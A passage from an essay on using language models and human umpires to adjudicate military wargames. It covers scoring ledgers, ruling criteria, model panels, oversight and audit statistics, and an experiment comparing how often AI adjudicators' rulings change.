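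Long plans are difficult for a similar reason. At the US Army War College, students usually submitted five to ten pages with a map each turn, according to War Room. Reducing ten pages to a few legal moves discards most of the plan, perhaps including the deception or timing that made it good. War Room also objects that running detailed rules takes time away from learning. Software removes the slow arithmetic that annoyed Prussian officers, and a model can answer questions about a long rulebook, but designers still have to write and test the rules before the game. Weller and colleagues found that waiting for the model's replies also lengthened rounds, although they used 2024 models and hardware.

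Rules also carry their authors' assumptions, as with Meckel's platoons, but a critic can find a written assumption more easily than a model's, change the number and rerun the game. Booth lists distortion from an unidentified bias among the drawbacks of an AI adjudicator. Rules become harder to check as they grow, however. Anyone can check the Long Game Project's formula, but Kelly Diaz, who manages the GenWar work at APL, told the same conference that she still couldn't do anything in AFSIM after a week of training. For most players, a large simulation is about as hard to question as a language model.

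### A ledger and a judged remainder

Fixed rules don't cover everything, but organisers can keep their benefits by openly dividing the work between rules and a judge. Epstein proposes a mechanical ledger for everything that software can check, such as resources spent, commitments kept and constraints broken. A judge, which may be a language model, handles the rest, and the organisers state how much of the final score the judge controls. Epstein suggests this for grading the work of AI systems, and notes that live exercises already separate bookkeeping from the umpire's judgement.

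Suppose a wargame uses fixed rules to award up to 85 points for ports held, ships lost and fuel used, and a model to award up to 15 for the effect on public opinion. Replacing the model can then change a team's total by at most 15 points out of 100. A team that leads by more than 15 points under the fixed rules will win regardless of the model's scores.

The limit constrains the outcome less when scores are close. If Blue has 66 points on the ledger and Red has 60, Blue's total could end anywhere from 66 to 81 and Red's from 60 to 75, so the model can choose the winner. With a pass mark of 70, it could also decide whether each team passes. Epstein makes the same qualification about thresholds and rankings. Organisers should therefore publish the ledger scores separately, so readers can see whether the judged points decided the result.

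A further problem is that results on one turn of a wargame affect the next. If the model rules on turn two that a neutral country closes its airspace, the ledger will accurately record fewer flights for the rest of the game. A model that controls only 15 per cent of the final score may therefore change most of the other 85. The designers could prevent this by letting judged results affect only the final score, but then public opinion would have no influence on the war. To give it some influence, they can let the model adjust a rule's result during play up to a set limit, such as two points on the die.

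## The case for limited judgement under written criteria

Under limited judgement, the rules supply a starting result and the model may raise or lower it within a set range, such as two points on the die. Supporters want written ruling criteria, agreed before play starts, that set this range and list the only kinds of reason that can justify a change.

This is a stricter form of semi-rigid adjudication than the Naval War College's, which lets the lead adjudicator overrule the rules completely. In the example of the two crane repairs, a limit of 15 percentage points would stop the adjudicator from lowering Red's chance from the rule's 60 per cent to 35. The adjudicator could still lower it to 50 per cent by naming something that made the repair harder and that a fixed table might not cover, such as lost tools.

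### Controls from the handbooks

The German Bundeswehr's *Wargaming Handbook*, according to Epstein's summary, says rulings should be quick, consistent and openly explained so that players keep their confidence in the game. Explaining and checking rulings takes time, so organisers who also want speed have to decide which rulings deserve the most care.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) covers games about changing what people believe and do. The Ministry considers expert rulings hard to follow and inconsistent over time, but thinks nobody has yet written rules for influence that players would trust. It therefore recommends several controls on the experts.

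One control is a confidence statement, written in words alongside the recorded reasons for an outcome. Confidence is different from odds. An umpire can be confident in giving a marksman with a long shooting record an 80 per cent chance of hitting the target, but may have very little basis for giving a provincial governor the same chance of changing sides. The analyst needs to know that before basing a finding on the result.

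The Ministry also wants organisers to use more than one adjudication technique and compare the results. Agreement between a table and a group of experts is some reason for confidence, while disagreement gives the analyst a range of possible outcomes. Doing this for every move would be slow, so the Ministry suggests doing it only for outcomes that could change the course of the game.

A red team, which attacks an organisation's plans and assumptions, should examine the ruling process during both design and play. With an AI adjudicator, the red team could also check whether confident wording alone changes the odds. The Ministry also suggests rotating adjudicators between repeated games. Organisers can rotate models too, but they should avoid switching mid-game because the new model may weigh the same argument differently.

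Limited judgement needs a starting result, which is hard to find for influence. The Ministry describes a diagram that UK Strategic Command used in a negotiation game. Arrows linked factors such as poverty, crime and a faction's political capital, so umpires could trace the effects of an investment or a patrol from one factor to the next. Experts could debate the result and redraw any arrow they disagreed with. In "deliberative" adjudication, a version of the semi-rigid method that the Ministry recommends for influence, the players join this discussion and help settle the outcome.

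The Ministry warns that techniques for quantifying influence usually make the figures "more consistent, not necessarily more accurate", and advises against using numbers without validated formulas. On that view, a 55 per cent chance that a governor defects is a convention that lets the game continue, and an analyst should not report it as an estimate of what real governors do.

### A sample set of ruling criteria

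The following set is an invented example for a game with a 20-sided die.

1. Start from the odds in the rules. Consider only the briefings, earlier results in this game and assumptions that any informed player would accept.
2. Give each argument 0, 1 or 2 points. Give 0 to an argument that repeats another, relies on an unsupported fact or describes something the starting odds already include.
3. Subtract the points against from the points for. Each point moves the chance of success by 5 percentage points, up to a maximum of 15 in either direction.
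4. If two actions cannot both succeed, hear the arguments on both and settle them with one roll. Never decide what another player agrees to. Ask that player.
5. If no rule covers the action, choose the nearest rule before reading the arguments and explain the choice.
6. Give an argument the same points as in earlier rulings, or name the difference between the cases.
7. Answer "not sure" if the ruling depends on a missing or contradictory fact, and name the fact. The game controller will supply it.
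8. Before the dice roll, each side may challenge the ruling once by pointing to a fact, an earlier ruling or one of these criteria. The other side may reply.
9. Report the points for each argument, the final chance of success, and low, medium or high confidence.

Much of the case for limited judgement comes from matrix games. In *Practical Advice on Matrix Games*, Mouat (2020) tells facilitators that one compelling reason may deserve two points and two or three weak ones may deserve one point between them. He also tells them to watch for long lists of trivial reasons and for players who reword a reason they have already used.

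The list of admissible facts can depend on what a game is studying. Epstein's exercise concerned AI agents that had broken into a company's servers, and its characters disagreed about what would prove the agents' intentions. He ran it under three standards of evidence. The first accepted the agents' written reasoning, the second accepted only their behaviour, and the third accepted the reasoning if another source supported it. Each adjudicator received the standard in force along with the action and the arguments.

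Mouat advises that when actions conflict, an earlier success stands because it has already happened, and he discourages players from reversing it. That works when players take turns. If the cells submit their plans together, Blue may try to keep a bridge open until dawn while Red tries to destroy it before then. Suppose each has a 60 per cent chance of success. With separate rolls, both would succeed 36 per cent of the time, and the bridge would have to be both open and destroyed. A single roll on whether the bridge is standing at dawn avoids this contradiction.

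Mouat calls it a common error to argue that another player has been persuaded, since that player is in the room and can answer. The adjudicator also should not guess whether a cell noticed a warning. Burns and colleagues suggest using move sheets and surveys after each move to find out what signals a side meant to send and what the other side understood.

The criteria use both the results and the reasoning of earlier rulings. The results count as facts, and Mouat gives an automatic bonus to arguments that build on earlier successes. The reasoning serves as precedent, which should stop the adjudicator from giving "experienced crew" two points for Blue and one for Red. The models in Epstein's test could see their own earlier rulings in the same game. Precedent can also preserve a mistake, so a ruling should stop serving as precedent once a player has successfully challenged it.

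Players have to challenge a ruling before the dice are rolled, because afterwards only the side that lost the roll has a reason to complain. Mouat (2025) warns umpires about the attitude "I lost; therefore, the game is bad!" Epstein's software has an option that shows the player the adjudicator's reasoning and allows one rebuttal before the roll, though he has not tested it. The limit matters because open discussion of rulings takes up every participant's time as well as the referees', as CSIAC notes.

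Some games make the argument a larger part of the ruling. *The Information Warfighter Exercise Wargame* (Paul, Welch and colleagues, 2024) provides rules for a US Marine Corps game with a panel of expert judges. As the UK Ministry of Defence describes it, the judges first score how difficult an action is and how well the team has planned it. The team then gives three reasons why the action will work, its opponents give three why it won't, and the team may answer with up to three more. The judges revise their scores and add one for the debate, and the combined scores set the number that the dice roll is compared with. The distance between the roll and that number determines how well or badly the action goes. Because the judges set the starting scores themselves, the procedure controls the argument more than it limits how far they can depart from a rule.

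### Forty fishing boats

Suppose Blue wants to carry an infantry company across a strait tonight in 40 fishing boats it hired on turn two. The rules give odds for ferries and naval landing craft but not for fishing boats. The adjudicator chooses the ferry rule because ferries are also civilian vessels with civilian crews. It starts at 45 per cent and then weighs the arguments.

| Argument | Points | Reason |
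|---|---|---|
| Blue: these boats go out every night, so Red's patrols will ignore them | +2 | The briefing describes the night fishing, and surprise matters greatly in a crossing |
| Blue: the skippers know the strait | +1 | Red received 1 point for local pilots on turn three |
| Blue: the crews are experienced | 0 | This repeats the point about the skippers |
| Blue: the boats are already under contract | 0 | The starting odds assume that Blue has boats |
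| Red: the soldiers have never landed from small boats | −1 | The briefing lists no such training |
| Red: the beaches are mined | 0 | No briefing or earlier result put mines there |

The total is +2, which raises the chance of success to 55 per cent. The adjudicator reports medium confidence because a fishing boat is only roughly like a ferry.

Red then challenges the ruling because the adjudicator overlooked the ban on night fishing that Red imposed on turn three. Under the ban, forty boats at sea would attract attention, so Blue's best argument loses its 2 points and the chance returns to 45 per cent. Blue now needs a 12 or more on the die instead of a 10 or more, so the challenge would change the outcome on a roll of 10 or 11. Red could find the error only because the adjudicator had written down which fact earned the points, since a ruling of 55 per cent with no explanation would have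 looked reasonable.

### From a room of people to a panel of models

The ruling still depends on one adjudicator's view of whether surprise deserves 1 point or 2. Mouat's estimative method gets around this by asking everyone:

1. The players finish arguing for and against the action.
2. Everyone present chooses a card showing a chance of success, without discussing it.
3. They all reveal their cards at the same moment.
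4. The facilitator combines the estimates, briefly discusses any extreme ones and rolls percentage dice.

Mouat draws on research into the "wisdom of crowds", which found that groups estimate well when their members know different things, judge independently and have some way to combine their views. Too much discussion can make a group's estimate worse. Having players reveal their cards at the same time prevents a junior officer from copying a general. Mouat also warns that competitive players may vote for their own side, and suggests they may have to sit out votes on their own actions.

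In 2020 he preferred the most common estimate or the median (the middle estimate), partly because both are quicker to find than an average. According to Epstein, the 2023 version of his guide recommends the median for groups of fewer than about twenty, since one extreme estimate hardly affects it. The guide also instructs organisers to record the spread of estimates, because disagreement among participants is a finding in an analytic game.

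In a separate method without dice, Mouat has participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "not sure" on whether an action succeeds. The estimative cards have no "not sure" option. When the majority is narrow, many unsure votes suggest a weak effect that few people care about, while hardly any suggest a divisive result, which might provoke a backlash that another player could exploit later.

Epstein combined these ideas in a panel of four models from different developers: Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6. Each received the same prompt and returned a difficulty, a modifier and a confidence score without access to the others' answers. A confidence score below 0.4 counted as "not sure", though no model gave a score that low. Unlike Mouat's participants, the models were not players, so they had no side to vote for. The rules also gave them no starting result. A designer who wanted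 limited judgement could give every model the same ruling criteria and starting odds.

Calling each model separately is an easy way to stop them from copying one another. It is harder to find models that know different things, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If all four share a false belief about beach landings, the panel will repeat it and appear unanimous.

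The organisers must also decide how to count an unsure member. They should not record the answer as 50 per cent, which is a definite estimate. Suppose two members give 80 and 85 per cent and the other two are unsure. The median of the two estimates is 82.5 per cent, but entering the unsure members at 50 would reduce it to 65. With half the panel unsure, the organisers would do better to find the missing fact than to use either figure. Technical failures need their own category. Epstein's software at first recorded two dropped connections as refusals to rule.

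### Combining the panel's rulings

When a ruling has two parts, the obvious way to combine several rulings is wrong. Epstein gives an example in which four members ruled on the same action:

| Member | Difficulty | Modifier | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | +3 | 50 per cent |
| B | 11 | +3 | 65 per cent |
| C | 17 | +9 | 65 per cent |
| D | 12 | +6 | 75 per cent |

The median of the four probabilities is 65 per cent. Epstein's first version took the median of each column separately. The middle difficulties, 12 and 14, give 13, and the middle modifiers, +3 and +6, give +4.5. With that pair of numbers, which no member proposed, a player would need at least 8.5 on the die. In practice that means a 9 or higher, a 60 per cent chance.

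The error is only 5 points here, but the two methods gave different results on 307 of Epstein's 378 actions. The average gap was about two points of difficulty and the largest was seven. A hypothetical panel of three shows how much larger the error can be. Two members think an action has an 80 per cent chance, but one writes this as difficulty 5 with no modifier and the other as difficulty 14 with +9. The third chooses difficulty 12 with no modifier, a 45 per cent chance. The median difficulty is 12 and the median modifier is zero, so the panel would adopt the third member's 45 per cent.

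The software should therefore convert each member's difficulty and modifier into a probability and take the median. If the game needs a difficulty, the software can convert the median back. For example, 65 per cent is a difficulty of 8 with no modifier. Disagreement should also be measured in probabilities, because difficulties alone can be misleading. In Epstein's example the difficulties range from 11 to 17, but the members who chose 11 and 17 gave the action the same chance. The software should record the range of probabilities, which is 50 to 75 per cent.

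### Loose readings, uneven use and unforeseen moves

One objection is that written criteria leave plenty of room for interpretation. A model might choose 60 per cent for the fishing boats first and then assign whatever points produce that figure. Software can do the sums and enforce the limit, leaving the model to supply only the points, but it can't determine whether surprise deserves 2 points. Worked examples and precedents narrow the model's choice of points but don't eliminate it.

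The choice of starting rule is a bigger loophole. If the adjudicator had compared the fishing boats to landing craft, and the rules gave landing craft 65 per cent, Blue would have gained 20 points before anyone made an argument, more than the 15 points the criteria allow for all arguments combined. Organisers can close the loophole by having a person approve the starting rule for any action the rules don't cover, and keeping that starting rule for the rest of the game.

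Models also differ in how often they adjust a rule under the same instruction. Epstein told two models to start from the rules and adjust where the argument justified it. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the rule's difficulty in 92.9 per cent of its rulings and Opus 5 in 16.4 per cent. Both results were consistent with the instruction, which let the model decide when an adjustment was justified. The sample criteria are more specific, and their limit on adjustments also restricts how far apart rulings can be. Two adjudicators who start from the same rule can differ by at most 30 points, so no more than 30 rolls in 100 would succeed under one and fail under the other.

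That is still a large difference for an important action. Organisers could set a smaller limit, or test the model beforehand on practice actions whose points they have already agreed. The limit should apply to the final chance of success, because a model that can also change the difficulty could get around a limit on the modifier alone.

The most serious objection concerns good moves that nobody foresaw when writing the criteria. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that common adjudication methods become unreliable on new problems with little experience or data to draw on. Suppose the fishing boat plan would work nine times in ten. The sample criteria would still cap its chance of success at 60 per cent, and the sponsor may read that the plan was a gamble. Epstein expects more detailed criteria to make judges agree more often but overlook more good actions that are not listed.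 He proposes to test this in grading AI systems by writing criteria at three levels of detail and planting correct but unlisted actions, but he has not yet run the test.

Mouat's practice offers a partial remedy. In his games a sensible argument succeeds without a roll unless somebody can give a reason why it might fail, so the limit doesn't apply to an original plan that the opponents can't fault. Organisers could add this rule to the criteria. They could also let the adjudicator refer a move that the criteria don't fit, provided that the adjudicator names the missing consideration, which the organisers would then add before the next game. The players still need a ruling during the current game, so a person at the table must have the authority to decide referred moves.

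## The case for keeping the ruling with a human umpire

The umpire who rules on moves that the written criteria don't fit could also rule on all the others. On this view, a language model may draft a ruling, do the sums and summarise the players' plans, but a named person makes the ruling and answers for it. If the model suggests a 55 per cent chance for Blue's fishing boats, the umpire can accept the figure, change it or ignore it. In each case the ruling is the umpire's, and the umpire can't defend it by blaming the software.

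Moorhouse, in Turn Zero, thinks AI often drafts a decent ruling, but when a senior player disputes it in front of everyone, somebody with the standing to settle the matter has to do so and defend the result. Careers can depend on such rulings. The U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Introduces Joint Warfighter Evaluation Pilot for Future Flag Officers* describes a programme that uses wargame scenarios to help determine whether senior officers are fit for promotion. An officer who does badly because of a doubtful ruling needs a person to appeal to.

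### Why people question an umpire more readily than a machine

*Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025), by three members of the Naval War College's wargaming department, gives the example of an aircraft carrier under missile attack. When a human umpire rules that the carrier survives, the reasoning is "transparent, debatable, and adjustable". Players can ask how many missiles the escorts shot down, and the umpire may reconsider. When a computer model gives the same answer, people often accept it without question.

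This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Compton and colleagues, writing about combat models as well as AI, think detailed charts and probabilities make it worse by giving guesses an air of scientific authority. Language models also explain their output fluently, which makes advice seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

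Calling a human umpire "transparent" overstates how reliably umpires can explain their rulings. Downes-Martin cites psychological research in which people confidently gave incorrect explanations for their own decisions. An umpire's stated reasons may therefore be as unreliable a record of the decision as a model's. The human umpire's advantage is that players are used to arguing with umpires, and an umpire has a reputation to protect. Even this advantage depends on who the players and the umpire are, because a junior officer may find it easier to dispute a chatbot's ruling than an admiral's.

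### How the Army War College divided the work

A few seminars played the US Army War College's Taiwan game over three days in academic year 2026. The first day covered six months of crisis and the last covered 72 hours of fighting. War Room describes how the faculty and the model worked through a turn:

1. The faculty issued an intelligence report and orders from higher headquarters.
2. Each team had an hour to submit a reconnaissance plan, which the faculty used to decide which enemy units to reveal.
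3. Each team briefed its plan for 30 minutes and handed in a written version with a map.
4. The faculty met to discuss the major results.
5. They gave the turn sheets to the model and told it to rely on the scenario and course material before anything on the internet.
6. The model looked for points where the two plans met or clashed, and recommended an outcome.
7. When the moves produced large-scale combat, the faculty decided the outcome themselves and the model wrote the damage assessment.
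8. One instructor briefed the main results immediately. The others prepared a detailed report, correcting the model's inventions, and delivered it 30 to 60 minutes later.

Writing a damage assessment requires judgement about the size of the losses as well as whether an attack succeeds. In one of the model's reports, the southern landing failed and two amphibious brigades lost about 70 per cent of their strength. In the north, one brigade held the seaport at Taichung with about 40 per cent of its original strength. If the faculty had decided only that the southern landing failed and the northern one partly succeeded, the model would have chosen how many troops the Chinese side had for its next turn, and a brigade at 40 per cent might lose a port that a brigade at 60 per cent would hold. An umpire who is responsible for the ruling has to approve the loss figures too, or give the model a range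 of losses before it writes the report.

The faculty called the trial a success, but they were judging their own work and did not say how many drafts they had to change. They also want a game that suits 400 students in 24 seminars, which would need 24 sets of capable umpires.

### How the Command and General Staff College divided it

The US Army Command and General Staff College gave AI a larger role in an exercise on 12 November 2025. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes how two groups of 16 student officers tested their own plans for reopening a contested sea area. Their AI agent ran on Vantage, an Army data platform, and held the scenario, military doctrine and tables of missile effectiveness. The officers entered each unit's task and location in a spreadsheet, and the agent returned a ruling of 800 to 1,200 words with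 losses, new positions and remaining supplies. The officers then conferred for 60 to 90 seconds, questioned anything doubtful and corrected it before the next turn.

They made the enemy more lethal when the agent underestimated how many missiles would arrive together, and they stopped supply units from moving without orders. They also checked the agent's odds against the tables, which gave a missile a 10 to 38 per cent chance of destroying its target. On turn six, the agent identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that their supply planners had missed. The two groups completed nine turns between them in under three hours, while groups working by hand completed one or two each.

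At the War College, people decided the big battles and the model filled in the details. Here the agent ruled first and people could overrule it, so the human check mattered much more. A 1,000-word ruling takes four minutes to read at about 250 words a minute. The officers may have read parts of it before they conferred, since a turn lasted 15 to 25 minutes, but a 90-second discussion is only long enough to cover the tables and whatever looks odd. A believable mistake in a paragraph that nobody raised would probably go uncorrected.

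The officers were also checking rulings on their own plans. They raised the enemy's lethality even though this worked against them, but a team competing to win would have good reason to correct only the errors that hurt it. An umpire from outside the planning group would avoid that conflict. The article, written by instructors and students from the exercise, lists the kinds of error they caught, but nobody measured how many they missed.

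### The jobs that stay with people

Moorhouse goes through a wargame from the first meeting with the sponsor to the final brief and finds many tasks he doubts a model could do well. Someone has to work out what the sponsor really wants to know, which often comes out over coffee. During play, a facilitator may notice that a player has gone quiet because the boss is in the next chair, while a transcript would show only the silence. If someone dismisses a Red move with "that would never happen", a person has to write it down and make sure it reaches the report.

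He expects checking to take more work, because AI produces far more text and all of it sounds right. The game plan should therefore state who checks the AI's output, what they check it against and who signs the report. He also worries about training. Most practitioners learned what good work looks like by spending years doing it badly, and AI drafting could deprive new ones of that practice. This is a problem for keeping a human umpire, because an umpire who has never ruled without an AI draft may lack the judgement to reject one.

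Meerveld et al. had wargaming experts compare texts written by people and by a language model for various wargaming tasks. The model matched or beat the human writers on every task that allowed a comparison, which is good evidence for letting models write. However, the comparisons mostly tested whether the text was useful, and a well-written ruling can still give the wrong odds.

Even sceptics of automation now use a good deal of it. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, November 2026), two of the three critics from the Naval War College and a new co-author describe Global 21, a game with over 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. They put simulation at the centre of adjudication because the game's objectives required accurate combat results. The software helped determine which ships each side could find and track. Adjudicators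 could react while it ran, and staff had to check its output and resolve unexpected results. The analysts also used an AI system to look for findings, but kept its findings separate from their own until they compared the two. Keeping people in charge of all this took more staff, expertise and space.

Other projects in 2026 gave AI tasks other than making rulings. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes plans for US Marines and other personnel to play against an AI opponent and review their games with a language model. Two students at the U.S. Naval War College built a tool that gives commanders data on possible moves and countermoves.

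### Five ways to oversee a ruling

Under **approval before release**, no ruling reaches the players until the umpire has accepted it, so a busy umpire delays the game. Under **override**, the model's ruling takes effect unless somebody objects, so a bad ruling goes through if the umpire is too busy to catch it. The difference can disappear under time pressure, because an umpire with twelve drafts to approve in five minutes will barely read most of them.

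Organisers often ask for a written reason when an umpire overrides a draft, so that an analyst can later see what changed and why. But if only overrides require a reason, accepting the draft is always less work, so the procedure encourages the automation bias it should prevent. Organisers can correct this by also asking for a one-line reason whenever the umpire accepts a draft on an important move.

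A **second umpire** helps most when they rule without seeing the draft or the first umpire's decision. Suppose each umpire misses one bad ruling in five. If their misses are unrelated, only one bad ruling in 25 gets past both. If they read the same persuasive draft, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the share that gets past both could stay close to one in five. A second ruling doubles the work, so it makes sense mainly for moves that could change the course of the game.

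A player appeal relies on the people who know the plan best and care most about the result. Each side will report errors that hurt it, but it can't dispute those it doesn't know about. If the umpire wrongly lets a Red submarine slip past Blue's patrol, Blue may learn of it only when a tanker sinks three turns later.

In an **audit**, reviewers examine a sample of rulings after the game, when they have time to read them properly. This is too late to correct the game, but if the sample is large enough, the sponsor can still use the audit to judge how far to trust the results.

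### What a clean audit proves

Suppose 5 per cent of an adjudicator's rulings are bad. Each ruling that the auditor picks at random then has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, and the chance that all 40 in a sample are sound is:

0.95⁴⁰ = 0.129, or about 13 per cent

About one audit in eight would therefore find nothing wrong with an adjudicator who gets one ruling in 20 wrong.

An auditor who has found no errors in 40 rulings needs to know how high the error rate could still be. The usual method is to find the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

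(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 0.072

A sample of 40 with no errors is therefore still consistent with an error rate of about 7 per cent. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer without a calculator. The table repeats both calculations for other sample sizes.

| Rulings in the sample | Chance of finding none if 5 per cent are bad | Error rate that a clean sample still allows |
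|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 40 | 13 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 60 | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 100 | 0.6 per cent | 3 per cent |

These figures assume a very large number of rulings. If a game has 200 rulings and ten are bad, a sample of 40 would miss all ten about 10 per cent of the time.

They also depend on the auditor recognising every bad ruling. An auditor who spots only 70 per cent of them would find none in 24 per cent of samples of 40, and a clean sample would be consistent with an error rate as high as about 10 per cent. A fluent explanation can persuade an auditor as easily as it can an umpire, so the second set of figures is probably more realistic.

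A random sample gives every ruling equal weight, but one bad ruling about a port on turn two can do more damage than nine about minor patrols. Auditors should check every ruling that changed the course of the game and a random sample of the rest. They should report the two results separately, because only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate among ordinary rulings.

### Checking under time pressure

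All of these arrangements depend on people noticing errors in a plausible draft. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar in medicine. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates in view. Each time, they had a time limit on half of the images.

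The AI improved the experts' performance overall. But in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing its bad advice. Time pressure made the errors from these switches larger but not more frequent. The experts also relied more on the AI when they had to hurry.

A common measure of this reliance is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

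Suppose an umpire would give a port repair a 40 per cent chance of success, reads an AI draft that gives it 70, and settles on 55. The umpire has moved halfway towards the draft, giving it a weight of 0.5. That is sensible if the draft is as good as the umpire's own judgement, but it does harm when the draft contains an error that isn't apparent. Using a related method, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own. Experts with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less, which supports Moorhouse's concern about training.

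The 7 per cent figure can't be used to predict the rate in wargames. A tumour image has a right answer, and pathologists estimate such percentages as part of their work. An umpire often rules on things nobody can measure, and reads a persuasive text instead of a single number, so the rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because players may object to a bad ruling. The AI helped the experts overall, so the experiment supports organising the checking well but doesn't support banning the drafts.

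The umpire could decide before seeing the model's ruling. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. An umpire could write down the odds, then read the model's draft and explain any change. This would lose much of the time the model was supposed to save, so organisers might require it only for important moves.

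According to the same summary, a model's explanations reduce over-reliance if checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone, and can increase it otherwise. An umpire can easily check a draft that cites the line in the briefing about Blue's two tugs, but three paragraphs on enemy morale may persuade the umpire without making the ruling easier to check. People also miss problems that an automated system fails to mention, so an umpire needs to look for what the draft left out, such as a minefield from turn one.

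*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) says that how reliably people can spot a language model's fabrications "remains an open question", and cites a leading law firm that submitted court filings with made-up cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and accountability. Making a named umpire answer for each ruling may therefore reduce the bias, but nobody has measured the effect in a wargame.

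### The umpire as the dominant player

Umpires are not neutral, even with a better check on the model. Downes-Martin calls adjudicators the dominant players, for reasons he set out at a 2011 conference and in more detail two years later. In a small battle, umpires mostly choose among known possibilities, but in an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, they must decide what could happen, what does happen and what each side finds out about it.

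The umpires understand the problem no better than the players do. If their expert advisers do know more, Downes-Martin asks why those advisers are not playing. The umpires' beliefs about how the world works become the rules, which they make up as the game proceeds. Seniority may not help. Downes-Martin cites research suggesting that experienced people overestimate their control over events that involve chance. In wargames before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese naval staff discounted the possibility of American carriers appearing on their fleet's flank, where the carriers did appear during the battle.

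Downes-Martin's remedy is to study the adjudicators as players. Analysts would record their backgrounds and behaviour, and ask them the same questions as everyone else. Before releasing a result, the umpires would write down what effect they want it to have on the players, what message they mean to send and what might go wrong. Each cell would then record what it thought the umpires were trying to make it do or believe. If the umpires meant a sunken frigate as an accident and Red took it as a warning, the analyst would know that Red's next move was partly a response to a misunderstanding. A 2009 Naval War College game tested part of this idea by comparing intended and perceived messages between players, but it did not study the adjudicators. Downes-Martin accepts that collecting the information may be a burden, but considers it necessary for a valid game.

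When an AI drafts the rulings, the analyst can compare the umpire with the model. Suppose an umpire changes the model's odds on 20 of Red's moves and raises them 15 times. If each change were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4 per cent of the time, so the umpire probably has a consistent reason. The umpire may favour Red, or the model may have underestimated Red and the umpire corrected it, as the officers did with the enemy's missiles. To tell which, the analyst would have to read the reasons for the changes and see how other adjudicators rule on the same 20 moves.

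## How often rulings change when only the adjudicator changes

In October 2026 Epstein published a comparison of AI adjudicators. He had several adjudicators rule again on 378 actions from nine finished games and counted the changed outcomes. He also had two of the models rule on the same actions more than once, to see how much a model's rulings vary when nothing has changed.

The games came from his firm's exercise about AI agents that broke into a company's servers. Seven roles, including the AI lab, the investigators and the regulator, act over six one-month turns. The nine games pair each of three standards of evidence with each of three sets of dice rolls, and each game contains 42 actions. A script supplied every action, so no player reacted to a ruling.

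### Freezing the dice and the moves

If an action has a 70 per cent chance of success and the software rolls a new die each time, chance alone will give two identical rulings different outcomes 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Epstein therefore kept the original roll for every action.

He kept the players' moves fixed for a similar reason. If a new ruling makes the investigators fail on turn two, real players would try something else on turn three, and by turn five the two games would contain different actions. Nobody could then tell whether a different result on turn five came from the ruling on that action or from the changes since turn two. Keeping the moves fixed separates these causes, but the experiment then measures an adjudicator's effect on single rulings, not on a whole game.

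In Epstein's worked example, a player gives an action a 60 per cent chance of success and the die shows 10. The published rules set the difficulty at 9 and add a modifier of +2, so the total of 12 succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action, sets the difficulty at 12 and adds nothing, so the roll fails.

Those two rulings imply chances of 70 and 45 per cent. They give different outcomes only on rolls of 7 to 11, which are five of the 20 faces, so a gap of 25 percentage points changes the outcome on one roll in four. Over many actions, the share of outcomes that change therefore roughly equals the average gap in probability, so if 16 per cent of outcomes change, the average gap is about 16 points. Epstein's figures roughly fit this. Replacing one model with another under free adjudication moved the implied probability by 20 points on average and changed 17.5 per cent of outcomes.

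Every AI adjudicator received the scenario brief, the standard of evidence, the action with its arguments, the role's resources and the adjudicator's own earlier rulings in that game. This information was the same under semi-rigid and free adjudication, which differed only in the adjudicator's freedom to set the difficulty.

### Running the same adjudicator twice

How often outcomes changed on a second run depended heavily on whether the model had a rule to start from. The table gives the share that changed, with 95 per cent intervals.

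| Model | Semi-rigid | Free | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9 per cent (1.3 to 4.9) | 15.9 per cent (12.6 to 18.9) | 13.0 points (9.5 to 16.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1 per cent (3.7 to 8.5) | 13.5 per cent (10.8 to 16.4) | 7.4 points (3.4 to 11.6) |

In a game of 42 actions, a second run of Opus would change about one outcome under semi-rigid adjudication and six or seven under free adjudication. Opus changed more outcomes under free adjudication in all nine games. Gemini did so in six games and changed the same number under both in the other three.

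Epstein expected the direction of this result, since a model that starts from a given number can vary less, so the size of the gap is more useful. Stability did not depend on copying the rule. Gemini kept the rule's difficulty in 92.9 per cent of semi-rigid rulings and Opus in 16.4 per cent, yet Opus had the lower noise floor. Opus seems to have made much the same adjustments each time, while Gemini could still vary the modifier.

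### Replacing the model

Two models disagree partly because each disagrees with itself, so a fair comparison has to subtract that noise. Suppose that, on its fixed roll, an action succeeds in 90 per cent of Opus's runs and 70 per cent of Gemini's. Two runs of Opus would disagree 18 per cent of the time and two runs of Gemini 42 per cent, an average of 30. One run of each would disagree 34 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). The difference between the models therefore accounts for only 4 of those 34 points. If *a* and *b* are the shares of runs in which the two models let an action succeed, then in general:

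disagreement between the models − average of their noise floors = (*a* − *b*)²

The right-hand side is zero when the models behave alike, however noisy they are. Epstein uses the same average as a threshold that the effect of changing the model must exceed.

| Opus replaced by Gemini | Outcomes changed | Average noise floor | Excess |
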